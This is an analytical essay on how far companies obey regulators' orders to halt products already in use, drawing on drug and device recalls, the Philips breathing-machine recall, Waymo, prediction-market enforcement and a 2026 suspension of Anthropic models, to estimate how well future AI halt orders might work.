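# How reliably organizations obey orders to halt a deployed technology, and what that implies for AI

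## What a halt order asks for and how obedience is measured

A halt order is a binding instruction from a public authority to stop selling, supplying or using a product that is already in use. Medicines regulators issue them for drugs and devices, road authorities for vehicles, and courts and legislatures for nearly anything. In June 2026 the US government issued one for two artificial intelligence (AI) models that Anthropic, the American company that makes them, was already selling. Governments may later order much larger halts to AI, such as a pause on new deployments or the shutdown of a whole class of models. Nobody has much experience with halts like these, so the best guide to how far an AI order would work is probably the record of organizations that were ordered to stop something else. Obedience here means how much of the forbidden use ends and how long it stays ended, whether or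 not the order was wise.

A compliance rate, the percentage of organizations that did as the authority told them, is a poor measure of obedience, partly because whether an organization has complied can depend on the date, and the order itself can change. In July 2025, after three deaths among people who had received gene therapies from the drug company Sarepta Therapeutics, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses medicines and medical devices, asked Sarepta to stop all shipments of Elevidys, its treatment for the muscle-wasting disease Duchenne muscular dystrophy. "The company refused to do so", the FDA announced the same day. The following Monday evening Sarepta gave in, according to BioSpace's *Sarepta Concedes to FDA Request, Suspends US Shipments of Elevidys*, and promised to suspend US shipments from the close of business on Tuesday 22 July. By 30 July shipments had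 resumed for patients who can walk, according to AABB's *Sarepta Resumes Select Gene Therapy Shipments Following FDA Recommendation* (2025), because investigators had concluded that the death of a boy in Brazil had nothing to do with the product. Sarepta would therefore count as noncompliant before that Monday and fully compliant on the Wednesday. A week later compliance was harder to define, because the FDA no longer wanted all of what it had asked for.

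Even on a fixed date, the percentage depends on which devices are counted in the total. In June 2021 the Dutch electronics company Philips began recalling machines that help people breathe while they sleep. When it settled with the US government, Philips reported that it had dealt with more than 99% of the "actionable registered" sleep therapy devices worldwide. That total excludes unregistered machines, so any still in use do not lower the percentage. The regulator's own test for closing a recall has a similar gap, because it mostly measures effort. Under the rules in FDA's *Recalls, Corrections and Removals (Devices)*, the agency terminates a recall when the firm has made all reasonable efforts and it is reasonable to assume that the product is gone.

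### Who has to act

Any measure of obedience also has to account for who has the duty to stop, which differs between instruments. A halt request has no legal force, though there is usually the threat of a formal order behind it. The organization that receives the request decides whether to comply, and it may refuse, as Sarepta did for a few days. Regulators like requests because they can be quick, whereas formally pulling a drug off the US market can take months or even years, according to the Associated Press article *Sarepta shares slide again as drugmaker bows to FDA pressure*. But requests can also be slow. *Medical Device Recalls* (2025), an audit for Congress by the US Government Accountability Office, describes a case in which the FDA wrote to a maker in November 2022 asking it to remove unapproved diagnostic devices from the market, but did not send an official recall request until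 August 2023. There was no recall until the maker agreed, and it sent notices to users later that August.

A halt order in the strict sense binds the organization it names. For medical devices, the FDA can issue a "cease distribution and notification order" if it finds a reasonable probability that the device would cause serious harm or death. The firm must then immediately stop distributing the device, notify doctors and hospitals, and instruct them to stop using it. After the firm has had a chance for a hearing, the FDA can extend the order into a mandatory recall. The rule's language is weaker for doctors and hospitals than for the firm. In the federal rule, as reproduced in FindLaw's *Communications concerning a cease distribution and notification or mandatory recall order*, the firm "shall" follow up with everyone who fails to respond, whereas doctors and hospitals "should" follow the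 notice's instructions. GAO found that the FDA has used this power four times since 1990, and not since 1992.

Voluntary recalls are also limited by what the FDA calls depth. Depending on the hazard and how widely the product has spread, a firm's recall plan may stop at wholesalers, extend to shops, or reach the final user. The plan also sets how many recipients will be contacted to check that they acted, which can be anywhere from all of them to none. A firm can therefore carry out its plan fully without anyone asking the people who have the product to give it up.

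A licence suspension takes away the permission to sell. In May 2025 the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended a pause in the use of the chikungunya vaccine Ixchiq for people aged 60 and over, which was advice to those who give and receive vaccines. The FDA lifted the pause on 6 August, then suspended the licence on 22 August, citing serious safety concerns (FDA, 2025). According to the maker, Valneva (2025), the suspension required it to stop shipping and selling the vaccine in the United States immediately. An authority can also restrict a licence without suspending it. In November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the driverless cars of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, from the state's freeways but still allowed them on city streets. Waymo operates its own cars, so no distributor or customer had to do anything.

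Court injunctions name the people they bind. When Philips settled, a federal court in Pennsylvania entered a permanent injunction by consent. FDA's *Federal Court Enters Consent Decree Against Philips Respironics* lists three Philips companies and Roy Jakobs, the parent firm's chief executive, among the injunction's targets. The decree restricts the production and sale of new breathing machines at several US sites until the company meets certain requirements. But it allows exports, as Brusco (2024) reported, and Philips planned to keep supplying new machines outside the United States.

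A US federal injunction binds the parties, their officers, agents, employees and lawyers, and anyone who knows of the order and acts in concert with them. It may not cover an independent seller. In 1998 the film company Paramount won a preliminary injunction that stopped the publisher Carol from distributing *The Joy of Trek*, a guide to living with a *Star Trek* fan. Carol had already shipped nearly 6,000 copies. Paramount wanted booksellers stopped too, but a New York judge found that the injunction did not cover them, so they could keep selling the copies they had in stock (Publishers Weekly, 1998).

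Finally, a legislature can pass a statutory ban, which applies to everyone who does the forbidden thing, whether or not the law names them. The most relevant example for software is the 2024 American law against TikTok and other apps controlled by a "foreign adversary". According to the Department of Justice's *Foreign Adversary Apps*, the law generally prohibits US companies from providing services that distribute, maintain or update such an app. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Passed Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act (HR 7251)*, the version that the House of Representatives passed in March 2024 worked through app stores and internet hosting services. People who already have the app on their phones don't break the law by opening it.

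In all these cases, the final user had no legal duty. The maker nearly always had one, and distributors and professionals sometimes did, though theirs was often worded less strictly. This affects the calculations below, because use can continue at any level the duty does not reach.

### Between obeying and refusing

Partial compliance means that the addressee acts on the order but some of the covered use continues. Sarepta is a slightly loose example because its partial halt came before the FDA's request. In June 2025 it stopped selling Elevidys for patients who cannot walk. When the FDA later asked it to stop all shipments, Sarepta said it would keep shipping to patients who can walk, as Myshko (2025) reported in *FDA Wants Elevidys Off the Market. Sarepta Said No*. For a few days, only part of the use that the FDA wanted to end had ended.

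A workaround is a change of label, formula, seller, route or place that lets people keep using a halted technology outside the order's wording or reach. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit (1962) considered a case in which a drug maker, Metabolic, was under a preliminary injunction and a separate company, United, bought the drug from it. Their contract allowed United to make the drug itself, or have someone else make it, if Metabolic could not supply it "for any reason whatsoever". Such a clause sets up a workaround in advance, because an injunction that binds only the first maker shifts the business to another. Switching to a different, lawful product is not a workaround, since a patient who moves to another firm's approved breathing machine has stopped using the halted one.

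Over-compliance is the opposite error, stopping more than the order requires. The US directive of 12 June 2026 barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from access to Anthropic's models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reported that the letter arrived at 5:21 pm and that the company had to disable both models for all customers to comply. Fortune (2026) reported that access ended for everyone late that Friday. Waymo, by contrast, went beyond its order by choice. California's restriction applied only within the state, but Waymo also pulled its cars off freeways in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. A spokesperson called this a voluntary extension while the company evaluated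 performance, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026).

After-the-fact legalization is permission for a product that people have already sold or used in breach of the rules, or under a suspended order. Under the TikTok law, a banned app becomes lawful again if its owner sells it in a way that the President determines has ended the foreign control. An app that kept running after the ban took effect and was then sold on those terms would have gone from illegal to legal without ever stopping.

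### The stopped share

The best measure of obedience is the stopped share, the fraction of earlier use that has ended by a given date after the order. It counts only use that the order covers, so over-compliance cannot push it above 100%. The order harmed the Americans who lost Fable 5 in June 2026, but their lost use does not count towards obedience.

Four numbers determine the stopped share. The first, *s*, is the share of use held by addressees who stop when told. It goes by use and not by heads: if nine small sellers obey and a tenth with half the market does not, *s* is 0.5. Next comes *c*, the share of those addressees' delivered product that really goes out of use. It depends heavily on what the product is. A breathing machine runs every night whether or not its maker still sells it, whereas Elevidys is a single intravenous dose, so once shipments stop only the doses already at hospitals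 are left to use. The third number, *w*, is the share of stopped use that comes back through workarounds. The last, *q*, is the chance that the order is still in force at the later date. The authority may lift the order, or a court may stay it, that is, suspend it while somebody contests it. A government may also leave a valid order unapplied, and for this purpose such an order is no longer in force, since its addressees can behave as though it were gone. If a lifted order brings all use back, then

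*expected stopped share = q × s × c × (1 − w)*

Suppose 1,000 machines are in use when a halt order is issued. Companies that obey account for 900 of them (*s* = 0.9), and 720 of those actually go out of use (*c* = 0.8). Workarounds bring back a fifth of the 720 (*w* = 0.2), or 144 machines, which leaves 576 stopped. So while the order stands, it has ended about 58% of the use. If there is a 70% chance that the order still stands a year later (*q* = 0.7), the expected number of machines stopped at that date is 403, or 40%. Several moderate losses together put this figure well below the 90% found by measuring only whether companies obeyed. The 40% is an average of two possible outcomes, 58% if the order still stands and nothing if it doesn't.

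Assuming that all use returns is a little harsh. When Elevidys shipments resumed, the hold remained for patients who cannot walk. If a quarter of the stopped use did not return after the halt was lifted, the invented case would give 45% instead of 40%. However, *q* is hard to guess even for people who follow an industry closely. The Associated Press reported that Ritu Baral, an investment bank analyst, expected the Elevidys pause to last three to six months. For most of the market, it ended in about a week.

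 For the others the hold had no end date.

Multiplying the four numbers is safe only if they are independent, and in practice they probably aren't. When a product is plainly lethal, makers stop at once, doctors throw away their stock, few customers look for a workaround, and the authority has no reason to lift the order. Customer pressure works the other way, because a more complete halt angers more customers, who then push harder to have it lifted. The June 2026 directive may be an example. Anthropic shut both models off for everybody, and the Commerce Department had lifted the controls by 1 July, as Zafar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*. But the department never explained the controls, so the breadth of the shutdown may have had little to do with their end.

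Suppose there are two equally common sorts of order. One sort stops 80% of use while in force and the other stops 35.2%, which averages to the 57.6% of the invented case. The chance of survival is 90% for one sort and 50% for the other, which averages to 70%. If the orders that stop more use are more likely to survive, the expected stopped share is (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.352 × 0.5) / 2, or about 45%. If they are less likely to survive, it is (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.352 × 0.9) / 2, or about 36%. Multiplying the averages gives 40% in both cases.

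In principle, the product is exact if each number is measured given the ones before it, so that *c* covers only addressees who stopped, *w* only use that really ended, and *q* only orders that addressees obeyed to that degree. But nobody has all four numbers for the same set of orders. An estimate has to combine numbers from different sets, perhaps *c* from medical devices and *q* from court cases. The orders in those court cases may have hurt far fewer or far more people than the order in question.

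## The first decision: obey, delay, sue or refuse

An organization that gets an order to stop can obey at once, stall, go to court, or simply carry on. Its choice determines *s*, the share of use held by addressees who stop when told, and for a company the choice is mostly about money. Let *π* be the profit per day from the use that the authority wants to end, and *T* the number of days before the authority can actually force the firm to stop. *F* is the penalty for having continued, *p* is the probability that the firm ends up paying it, and *G* is what the firm would lose by angering the regulator, for instance through slower approval of its other products. A firm that cares only about money continues if

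*π × T > p × F + G*

The economist Gary Becker analysed crime in a similar way in 1968, by weighing the gain against the expected punishment.

Suppose a hypothetical firm earns $100,000 a day from a product, and the authority needs 300 days to get a court order to halt it. The firm would earn $30 million by continuing until then. It would also face an even chance of a $20 million penalty and lose the regulator's goodwill, worth $15 million, for an expected cost of $25 million, so it continues. If the authority needed only 60 days, the firm would earn $6 million by continuing, so it would stop. The break-even point is 250 days.

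Taking back the profits has a large effect. If the penalty is $20 million plus everything the firm has earned since the order, and the firm has an even chance of paying, it expects to keep only half of each day's profit. The break-even point then moves from 250 days to 500. A fixed fine would have to rise from $20 million to $70 million to have the same effect. If the firm is certain to pay, continuing is never worthwhile, however slow the authority is.

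Stalling increases *T* without an open refusal. Suing can also increase *T*, and it can reduce *p*, because a court that stays an order usually removes the threat of punishment while the stay lasts. When the FDA ordered the vaping company Juul's products off the US market in 2022, Juul got a temporary stay the next day and kept selling. A lawsuit might also let a company keep its market permanently, which the inequality doesn't include. Open refusal doesn't change *T* or *p* and probably raises *G*.

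The inequality also assumes that the firm would lose all the profit up to day *T* by obeying. If the firm expects the authority to let it restart after a week, obeying costs only a week's profit. The inequality also treats the firm as one person, but the executives who decide may care much more about their own liability than about the company's.

### Device makers nearly always go first

US medical device recalls appear to show near-perfect obedience. GAO counted 3,934 recalls in fiscal years 2020 to 2024. In 3,788 of them, or 96%, the maker found the problem itself and started the recall. In another 145, the FDA found a violation and told the maker, which then recalled the device. One recall followed a formal FDA request, and none followed a mandatory order. The FDA has only ever mandated four device recalls, all between 1990 and 1992, for a wheelchair lift, a ventilating system, a feeding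 pump and a disinfecting solution.

This is unsurprising given the inequality. A recall can be a correction, such as a software update or a repair, so the maker often loses little by acting. If it doesn't act, *F* includes lawsuits from patients hurt after the company knew about the defect. A maker that expects to have to recall anyway also has a good reason to do it before the FDA asks, because it keeps more control. According to GAO, a maker that starts a recall writes its own recall plan, and FDA officials told the auditors that the agency has no legal authority to impose the changes it recommends. When the FDA requests the recall, the agency writes the plan.

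"Voluntary" covers some slow responses too. In 2023 an FDA investigator found that a company's warming blankets, which hospitals use for hypothermia, had overheated and burned patients, and that the company had not reported the burns as it had to. The agency sent a warning letter in March 2024. The company began its recall that December, nine months later. In another of GAO's examples, the FDA wrote to health care providers in 2022 about silicone breathing tubes that could block a patient's airway. Two days later the maker sent customers a safety notice with updated advice. It did not tell them to remove the tubes and stop using them until July 2024, after 77 complaints. Both recalls count as voluntary, because the FDA mandated neither. (How much of the recalled stock actually leaves hospitals and homes is another matter again.)

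A more basic reason not to read these figures as a compliance rate is that GAO's data include only recalls. A recall can't begin until the maker agrees to FDA's request, so any request that a maker turned down would be missing, and we can't use the data to work out how many requests failed.

Even a complete list of demands would have a selection problem, because neither the demands regulators make nor the ones firms fight are random. Suppose regulators make 1,000 demands. In 950 of them, stopping is cheaper for the firm than continuing, and 99% of the firms obey. In the other 50, the product is the firm's main business and the law is unclear, and only 20% obey. The overall rate is 95%, which describes the first group well but is useless for the second. An order to pause an AI company's main product would belong to the second group.

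The disuse of the mandatory power since 1992 has two possible explanations. The threat may be so credible that makers always give in before the FDA has to use it, or the FDA may avoid demands it would have to enforce and settle for what the maker offers. GAO's statement that makers almost always start a recall before the FDA has to mandate one is compatible with both. The nine months that the blanket maker took to act on its warning letter suggest that the second explanation is at least partly right. Since neither explanation involves a contested order, evidence about those has to come from other cases.

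### Three days of refusal, and thirty months

Sarepta's refusal to stop shipping Elevidys is a useful case because its dates are known exactly. The company had already announced the deaths of two Elevidys patients, one in March 2025 and one in June, and had stopped shipping to patients who cannot walk. Pharmaceutical Technology's *Sarepta halts Elevidys shipments following FDA pressure* recounts that news of a third death came out on Thursday 17 July. The patient, a 51-year-old man, had received a different Sarepta gene therapy in an early trial for limb-girdle muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease.

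On Friday 18 July, Reuters reported that the FDA was about to ask Sarepta to stop all shipments. The FDA had not yet asked the company for anything. Sarepta's shares were down nearly 35% that afternoon, according to *US FDA to request Sarepta to stop all shipments* (Satija, 2025). Sarepta (2025) later told families in a letter that it had learned of the plan from the media, and that the FDA informally requested a voluntary halt later that afternoon. The company refused. By 7:57 pm Eastern time, the patient group Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy had posted the FDA's announcement of the refusal in its running log (PPMD, 2025).

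In the same announcement, the FDA also put Sarepta's limb-girdle trials on hold and told the company that the approval for Elevidys should cover only patients who can walk. It also revoked the "platform technology designation", a status for technology that a company can reuse in several drugs, from the virus that carries the treatment into the body. On Saturday Sarepta was still explaining its position to families, but on Monday 21 July it gave in and agreed to pause shipments. Sarepta (2025) described the pause as voluntary and temporary, to give it time to answer the FDA's questions and finish the new safety label. The pause began the next day and lasted about a week for patients who can walk, until the FDA recommended resuming their shipments.

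*p × F* was close to zero, since nobody can be fined for declining a request. *T* was uncertain, because withdrawing a drug can take years, but the FDA can also suspend the licence of a biological product like Elevidys at once, as it did with the vaccine Ixchiq a month later. *G* was very large. Sarepta needed the FDA for its trials, its next drugs and the label of the one it was selling, and by Friday evening it had seen what the agency could do on each of them.

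The evidence that those measures were retaliation is weak. The agency gave safety reasons, and one of the three deaths had occurred in a limb-girdle trial, so it might well have imposed the hold anyway. The FDA also announced the measures together with the refusal, so it may have decided on them earlier. The regulator was not the only source of pressure, because much of the fall in the share price came before Sarepta had refused anything. Sarepta, which had no legal duty to stop and believed in its product, held out for three days.

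The makers of Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth, kept it on the market for two and a half years after the FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing its approval in October 2020. The FDA had approved the drug in 2011 on preliminary evidence, on condition that the maker confirm the benefit in a further trial, but the trial found no benefit. US law entitles the maker to a hearing before a withdrawal, and the maker asked for one. At the hearing in October 2022, outside advisers voted 14 to 1 for withdrawal. In March 2023 Covis, which by then owned the drug, offered to take it off the market itself but wanted time to wind down. The FDA ended the approval on 6 April 2023, effective at once.

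Selling Makena was legal throughout, so again there was no penalty, and *T* was about 900 days. Makena probably differed from Elevidys in *G*. The case against Makena was that it did not work, and regulators see it as normal for a company to use its right to a hearing in such a dispute. Sarepta, by contrast, was defending its shipments the day after news of a third death. Covis also had a fairly reliable timetable, whereas Sarepta had to guess what the FDA would do the following week. When firms have a right to be heard before an order is made, the formal procedure protects them from mistaken orders, but it also lets them predict how long they can safely wait.

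### Prediction markets

Both drug makers depended on a single regulator. The American fight over prediction markets is closer to a case where firms don't need the goodwill of the authority giving the order. A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts on whether something will happen, such as a team winning a game. Kalshi, the largest US operator, began offering sports contracts in January 2025. Many states regard this as unlicensed sports betting. Kalshi argues that its contracts are "swaps", a type of financial contract that only a federal agency, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), may regulate.

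The states began with cease-and-desist letters, in which a regulator declares a business illegal and demands that it end. A firm that ignores such a letter can usually keep running until a court steps in, so the letter is closer to a halt request than to a halt order, whatever the regulator calls it. Nevada sent the first one to Kalshi on 4 March 2025. Ohio wrote to Kalshi, Robinhood and Crypto.com on 31 March, and Illinois wrote to the same three a day later, according to a chronology by the gambling news site InGame. By October at least six states had written to Kalshi, which had answered four of them with federal lawsuits, InGame reported. In December Connecticut became at least the eleventh state with legal sports betting to send such letters, according to Dorson (2025).

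Nevada's case is the easiest to follow because the Nevada Gaming Control Board has published a list of every step up to June 2026. The last column shows the number of days from the state's first action to the first court order or agreement that limited the firm.

| Firm | Nevada's first move | The firm's lawsuit | What first limited the firm | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi | Letter, 4 March 2025 | 28 March 2025 | State court order, 20 March 2026 | 381 |
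| Robinhood | Letter warning it not to start, 8 May 2025 | 19 August 2025 | Agreement after a court defeat, 25 November 2025 | 201 |
| Crypto.com | Letter, 20 May 2025 | 4 June 2025 | Agreement after a court defeat, 14 October 2025 | 147 |
| Polymarket | State lawsuit, 16 January 2026 | None listed | State court order, 29 January 2026 | 13 |
| Coinbase | State lawsuit, 2 February 2026 | None listed | State court order, 5 February 2026 | 3 |

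All three firms that got letters sued, and none of them agreed to limit its business until a court had ruled against it. Once Nevada sued in its own courts, *T* was short, and the state had temporary orders within 3, 13 and (for Kalshi) 31 days. *T* was long for Kalshi because the company had sued first and won an injunction. On 9 April 2025 a federal judge, Andrew Gordon, barred Nevada from enforcing its gambling law against Kalshi. That protection lasted 230 days, and Kalshi was not disobeying anybody during that time. Gordon later refused Crypto.com the same protection. *What Happens in Nevada … May Impact Prediction Markets and Sports Gambling*, by the law firm Manatt, noted that this refusal called the earlier ruling into question. Six weeks after the refusal, the court dissolved Kalshi's injunction as well.

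Crypto.com and Robinhood both agreed to limit their Nevada contracts on the day they lost. Kalshi didn't, and Nevada needed a lawsuit, a temporary order and an injunction to restrict it. Even then, the board asked the court on 4 June 2026 to hold Kalshi in contempt for violating the injunction. The firms probably responded differently because they had different amounts at stake. Event contracts are nearly all of Kalshi's business, but only one of several businesses for Robinhood, a stockbroking app, and Crypto.com, a cryptocurrency exchange. In December 2026, 21 months after its first letter, the board announced that it had restricted every unlicensed prediction market known to have operated in the state, according to Gouker (2026), in *Kalshi Doesn’t Want SCOTUS To Take Case Yet, But Nevada Does*.

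Ohio is a rare case where responses can be counted, because it gave many firms the same deadline. On 2 October 2026 its casino regulator sent notices to ten companies (Zuckerman 2026, *Ohio cracks down on prediction markets as they flood elections with cash*), with a deadline of 16 October (ReadWrite 2026, *Robinhood Event Contracts Face Ohio Deadline*). Six days after the deadline, only one of the ten was complying, the small operator Plus500US (Linnehan 2026, *Plus500US Only Prediction Market Operator in Adherence With Ohio C&D*). By 9 November the regulator counted five firms that had complied or agreed to, two that were suing and three that were still in talks (Tupikova 2026, *Robinhood, Coinbase, Gemini and Moomoo Drop Ohio Sports Contracts*).

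Compliance was 10% shortly after the deadline and 50% about three weeks later. Kalshi is not among the firms named as leaving in these reports, so the share of trading that ended could be much lower than the share of firms that left. Some of the compliance was negotiated. Robinhood stopped offering new sports contracts in Ohio, and in return the state agreed not to take action against it while the federal courts decide whether the contracts are legal, according to Law360's *Robinhood Agrees To Pause Sports Event Contracts In Ohio*. A firm in that position gives up *π* for a while, avoids *p × F*, and keeps its chance of returning to the market. For a firm with other sources of income, this may be better than simply obeying or fighting.

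Utah went furthest against Kalshi, which had sued the state in February 2026 and kept operating there. On 28 October the attorney general, Derek Brown, filed 14 criminal charges, 13 of them felonies, against the company and its two founders, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *After Kalshi pulls out of Utah, state moves to drop criminal charges* (2026). On 23 November Kalshi announced that it had halted trading in Utah. The next day Brown asked the court to drop the charges and warned that "if it returns, so will the charges". The halt covered new positions. Customers kept their existing contracts and could close them out and withdraw their money, according to Levy (2026), in *Utah asks to drop charges against Kalshi and its founders*.

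Prosecuting the founders seems to have done in a month what letters and lawsuits had not done in most of a year. That is plausible, since a company can treat a fine as a cost of doing business, but not a founder's prison sentence. Kalshi gave a different reason, saying it stopped once it became clear that a federal judge would not immediately block Utah's efforts to shut it down. *F* went up and the hope of a longer *T* disappeared in the same few weeks, so we can't tell from one case which mattered more. Utah is also still asking a state court to make Kalshi give up the profits it made there, which is the kind of penalty that makes waiting less attractive.

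Kalshi's behaviour makes more sense given how its other regulator, the CFTC, has acted. The CFTC sued Utah to protect the company a day before the state filed its charges (Vladeck, *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess*, 2026). It has also pressed the exchanges it supervises to ease their geographic restrictions (The Defiant, *Kalshi Loses Maryland Sports-Betting Appeal in Split Ruling*, 2026). An exchange that leaves a state to please the state's gambling regulator may therefore annoy the agency its whole business depends on. For Kalshi, *G* weighed in favour of continuing.

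Three of the four federal appeals courts that have ruled on Kalshi have sided with the states. The exception is the court that covers New Jersey, which ruled that the state could not regulate the company. The court that covers Nevada held in August 2026 that trading sports contracts on Kalshi is gambling (CBS News, *Court hands U.S. states a win*). On 17 November a fourth court ruled 2–1 that Kalshi could not stop Maryland from enforcing its rules (Raymond, 2026, *Kalshi loses bid to prevent Maryland from policing prediction market*). In Louisiana, a state judge told Kalshi, Polymarket, Coinbase and several others to cease operations temporarily (Law360, *La. Judge Halts Sports Event Contracts Over Gambling Claims*). Kalshi did win a reprieve in New York in the same week that it left Utah. The industry used to reject state regulation outright but has begun to support it, including a bill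 in New York (Gouker, 2026, *Can Prediction Markets Thread The Needle On State Taxation And Regulation?*).

The question will probably end up in the Supreme Court. On 4 December 2026 the CFTC finalized rules that explicitly put sports contracts under federal jurisdiction, according to The Information's *Kalshi Asks Supreme Court to Delay Review of Prediction Markets Case*. The following Monday Kalshi asked the justices not to take up New Jersey's appeal yet, and to send two of the rulings against it back to the lower courts, which had not considered the new rules. On the same day Nevada, which had won its case, urged the court to hear a case immediately, and 34 states and the District of Columbia backed the request. Kalshi says it wants legal certainty, and it may sincerely think that the new rules improve its chances. But it also earns money on every day of delay in each state where no court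 has stopped it.

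## Retrieving what has already been delivered

Kalshi could end new trading in Utah from its own computers, but a company that makes pumps or cars has to find the ones it has already sold and get whoever has them to act. The share of an obedient firm's delivered product that goes out of use is *c*. The best evidence is on medical devices and vehicles, because US regulators ask firms to report how many units they have dealt with. Nearly all of these firms had agreed to act, so the shortfalls below arose after the decision to obey. When a recall repairs a product that the owner keeps, *c* is the share of units that can no longer be used in their defective state.

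### From notice to termination

GAO's *Medical Devices* (2011), an earlier audit by the same congressional office, gives the most detailed account of how device recalls go. It examines 53 recalls that firms began between 2005 and 2009, all in Class I, the FDA's category for recalls where serious harm or death is reasonably probable. GAO took every such recall with an available file at the four FDA district offices with the most files. The sample isn't random, but it covers 40% of the period's 131 Class I recalls.

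A recall starts when the firm writes to its customers, who may be distributors, hospitals, shops or patients, and tells them to return the device, have it fixed or stop using it. Some devices are missed at this step because the firm often knows only whom it sold to. Hospital officials told GAO that makers frequently write to the department that received the device, which may not be the best one to track it down. Some hospitals had no system for tracking devices, so staff had to search by hand, sometimes at several sites. People who bought glucose test strips in a shop may never have heard of the recall.

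The firm then does effectiveness checks, asking customers whether they got the notice and acted on it. In 2011 the FDA recommended checking every customer in a Class I recall, but only 10% in Class II, the middle category, and 2% in Class III. Class II made up 88% of the recalls that GAO counted in its 2025 audit. If the FDA still uses the same levels, a firm can skip 90% of its customers in most recalls. Industry representatives told GAO in 2011 that the FDA was generally satisfied with three attempts to reach customers.

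The FDA then checks on the firm through audit checks, in which an investigator phones or visits a distributor or user and asks the same two questions. GAO read 2,196 of the resulting forms. The FDA had done audit checks in 45 of the 53 recalls, averaging 51 per recall. In 17 of those 45, its investigators did fewer checks than the agency had assigned.

When one firm recalled a defibrillator that could fail to deliver a strong enough shock, 35 of 67 checks found a problem, generally that the user hadn't received the notice or hadn't followed it. In the recall of an implantable drug pump, 14 of 68 doctors had not received the notice or could not remember it. Investigators marked the recall ineffective in eight of those 14 cases and effective in the other six, sometimes because the firm could prove that it had notified the doctor. GAO picked these two recalls to illustrate inconsistent grading,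 so their failure rates may not be typical.

By 2025 the FDA was checking recalls less. Its officials told GAO that they often skipped in-person audit checks and reviews of firms' progress reports because they lacked the staff. *Recalls* (Newberger, Mullen and Walsh, 2025) points out that GAO's data end before the FDA's staff cuts of 2025.

A recall is complete when the firm has done everything in its plan and the FDA accepts this. In 2011 the FDA did not require firms to retrieve any minimum share of devices. In 21 of the 40 completed recalls, GAO found no record that the FDA had done anything beyond its audit checks to verify the result, such as watching the firm destroy the returned devices.

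Delays in terminating a recall, the step at which the FDA closes the file, can hide devices that are still in use. In February 2006, one firm asked the FDA to close its recall of a portable defibrillator. The agency did not take up the request until May 2010, when it learned that 91 users had never confirmed a required upgrade and that 13 devices were missing.

In another case the firm retrieved every device, but the hazard returned when it relaunched the product. Screws in a spinal implant were working loose, so the maker recalled the implant in December 2005 and relaunched it with a fix in April 2006. The FDA did not inspect the factory until September 2007, when it found the fix inadequate. By then the agency had reports of five patients who had needed surgery because of the relaunched product. The second recall began in May 2009.

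Recalls take a long time to complete. In the 2011 audit, Class I recalls that the FDA had terminated took an average of 516 days. The firm took 266 of those days to complete its work, and the FDA took another 250 to close the file. For recalls begun in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, the Class I average was 632 business days, or about two and a half years. The two audits may count days differently. Both averages leave out recalls that are still open, so the true durations are longer.

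Of the 3,934 recalls in the 2025 audit, 62% were ongoing, and 880 of those had begun before October 2022. The FDA had terminated only 98 of the 350 Class I recalls.

### Devices that never came back

Of the 53 recalls GAO checked, 13 were still under way at the time. Among the other 40, firms had corrected or removed every device in 19 and had failed to do so in 21. In some cases the firm could not find the customer, or the customer could not find the device, had already used it, or had thrown it away. A few users refused to cooperate, including buyers of a magnetic device for back pain and arthritis that the FDA had never authorized, who would not return it even after the agency's warnings.

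A recall of tracheal tubes in medical kits for children shows why retrieval rates are hard to interpret. The firm had distributed 1,400 tubes and got 200 back, a retrieval rate of 14%. It said that hospitals had probably used the rest. If so, the recall retrieved every tube that was still usable, and *c* was 100%. If half of the missing tubes were still in kits, the recall retrieved 200 of 800 usable tubes, and *c* was 25%.

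GAO's appendix lists 21 incomplete recalls, and for 16 of them it gives both the number of units recalled and the number corrected or removed. Across those 16, firms corrected or removed 114,019 of 957,725 units, or 12%. But insulin syringes and heating pads make up 92% of that total, so it is more useful to sort the recalls by the firms' own explanations.

| What was recalled | Recalls | Units recalled | Corrected or removed | Share |
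|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products that the firm thought users had largely used up, lost or thrown away | 8 | 910,624 | 69,245 | 8% |
| Implants (two defibrillators, a pacemaker, a drug pump) | 4 | 46,650 | 44,378 | 95% |
| Equipment (a ventilator, a glucose monitor, a centrifuge part) | 3 | 352 | 340 | 97% |
| Intravenous tubing, no explanation given | 1 | 99 | 56 | 57% |

The 8% is nearly useless as an estimate of *c*, because owners had probably disposed of most of those units before the notice arrived. But the firms were mostly guessing about how many were left. The maker of the heating pads recalled them six years after manufacture because an electrical fault could start fires. It recovered 119 of 408,599 and assumed that owners had disposed of most of the others. If 5% were still in use, that would be more than 20,000 heating pads.

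The 95% for implants may be too high, since a "corrected" implant can still be inside the patient. In the drug pump recall that the FDA audited, the firm told doctors to monitor patients who already had the pump. For the pacemaker and the two defibrillators, the missing units were ones the firm had sold but had no implant record for. The figure may therefore be closer to the share of devices that firms could trace to a patient.

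All 16 recalls fell short of full retrieval. If the 19 complete recalls count as 100% and each recall is weighted equally, the average recall retrieved about 81% of its units. That average excludes the 13 unfinished recalls, which may well be harder.

### The Philips breathing machines

The Philips recall was much larger than any of these. The sound-damping foam in the company's machines could break down, and users might then breathe in particles or chemicals from it. *Philips CPAP Recall* (Chen, 2026) puts the number of affected devices at 15 million. Most were machines for sleep apnoea, a condition in which breathing keeps stopping during sleep, and the rest included ventilators.

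Many owners were hard to reach because they had the machines at home. ProPublica and the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette found that some did not learn of the recall for months or years and kept using their machines. Philips asked owners to register their devices and closed registration in the United States and Canada at the end of 2024. By 2 February 2026 it had dealt with the machines of 2.683 million American sleep patients, according to Sleep Review.

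The company's 99% figure leaves out unregistered machines, as well as registrations that are not "actionable" because they lack information needed to finish the job (Philips Respironics, *June 2021 recall of certain CPAP, BiPAP and Mechanical Ventilator devices*, 2021). If Philips had 10 million actionable registrations from 15 million devices, 99% of registrations would be 66% of devices. The real number of registrations could be higher or lower, and some unregistered machines are surely in cupboards or landfill, so we can't work out *c* from what Philips has published.

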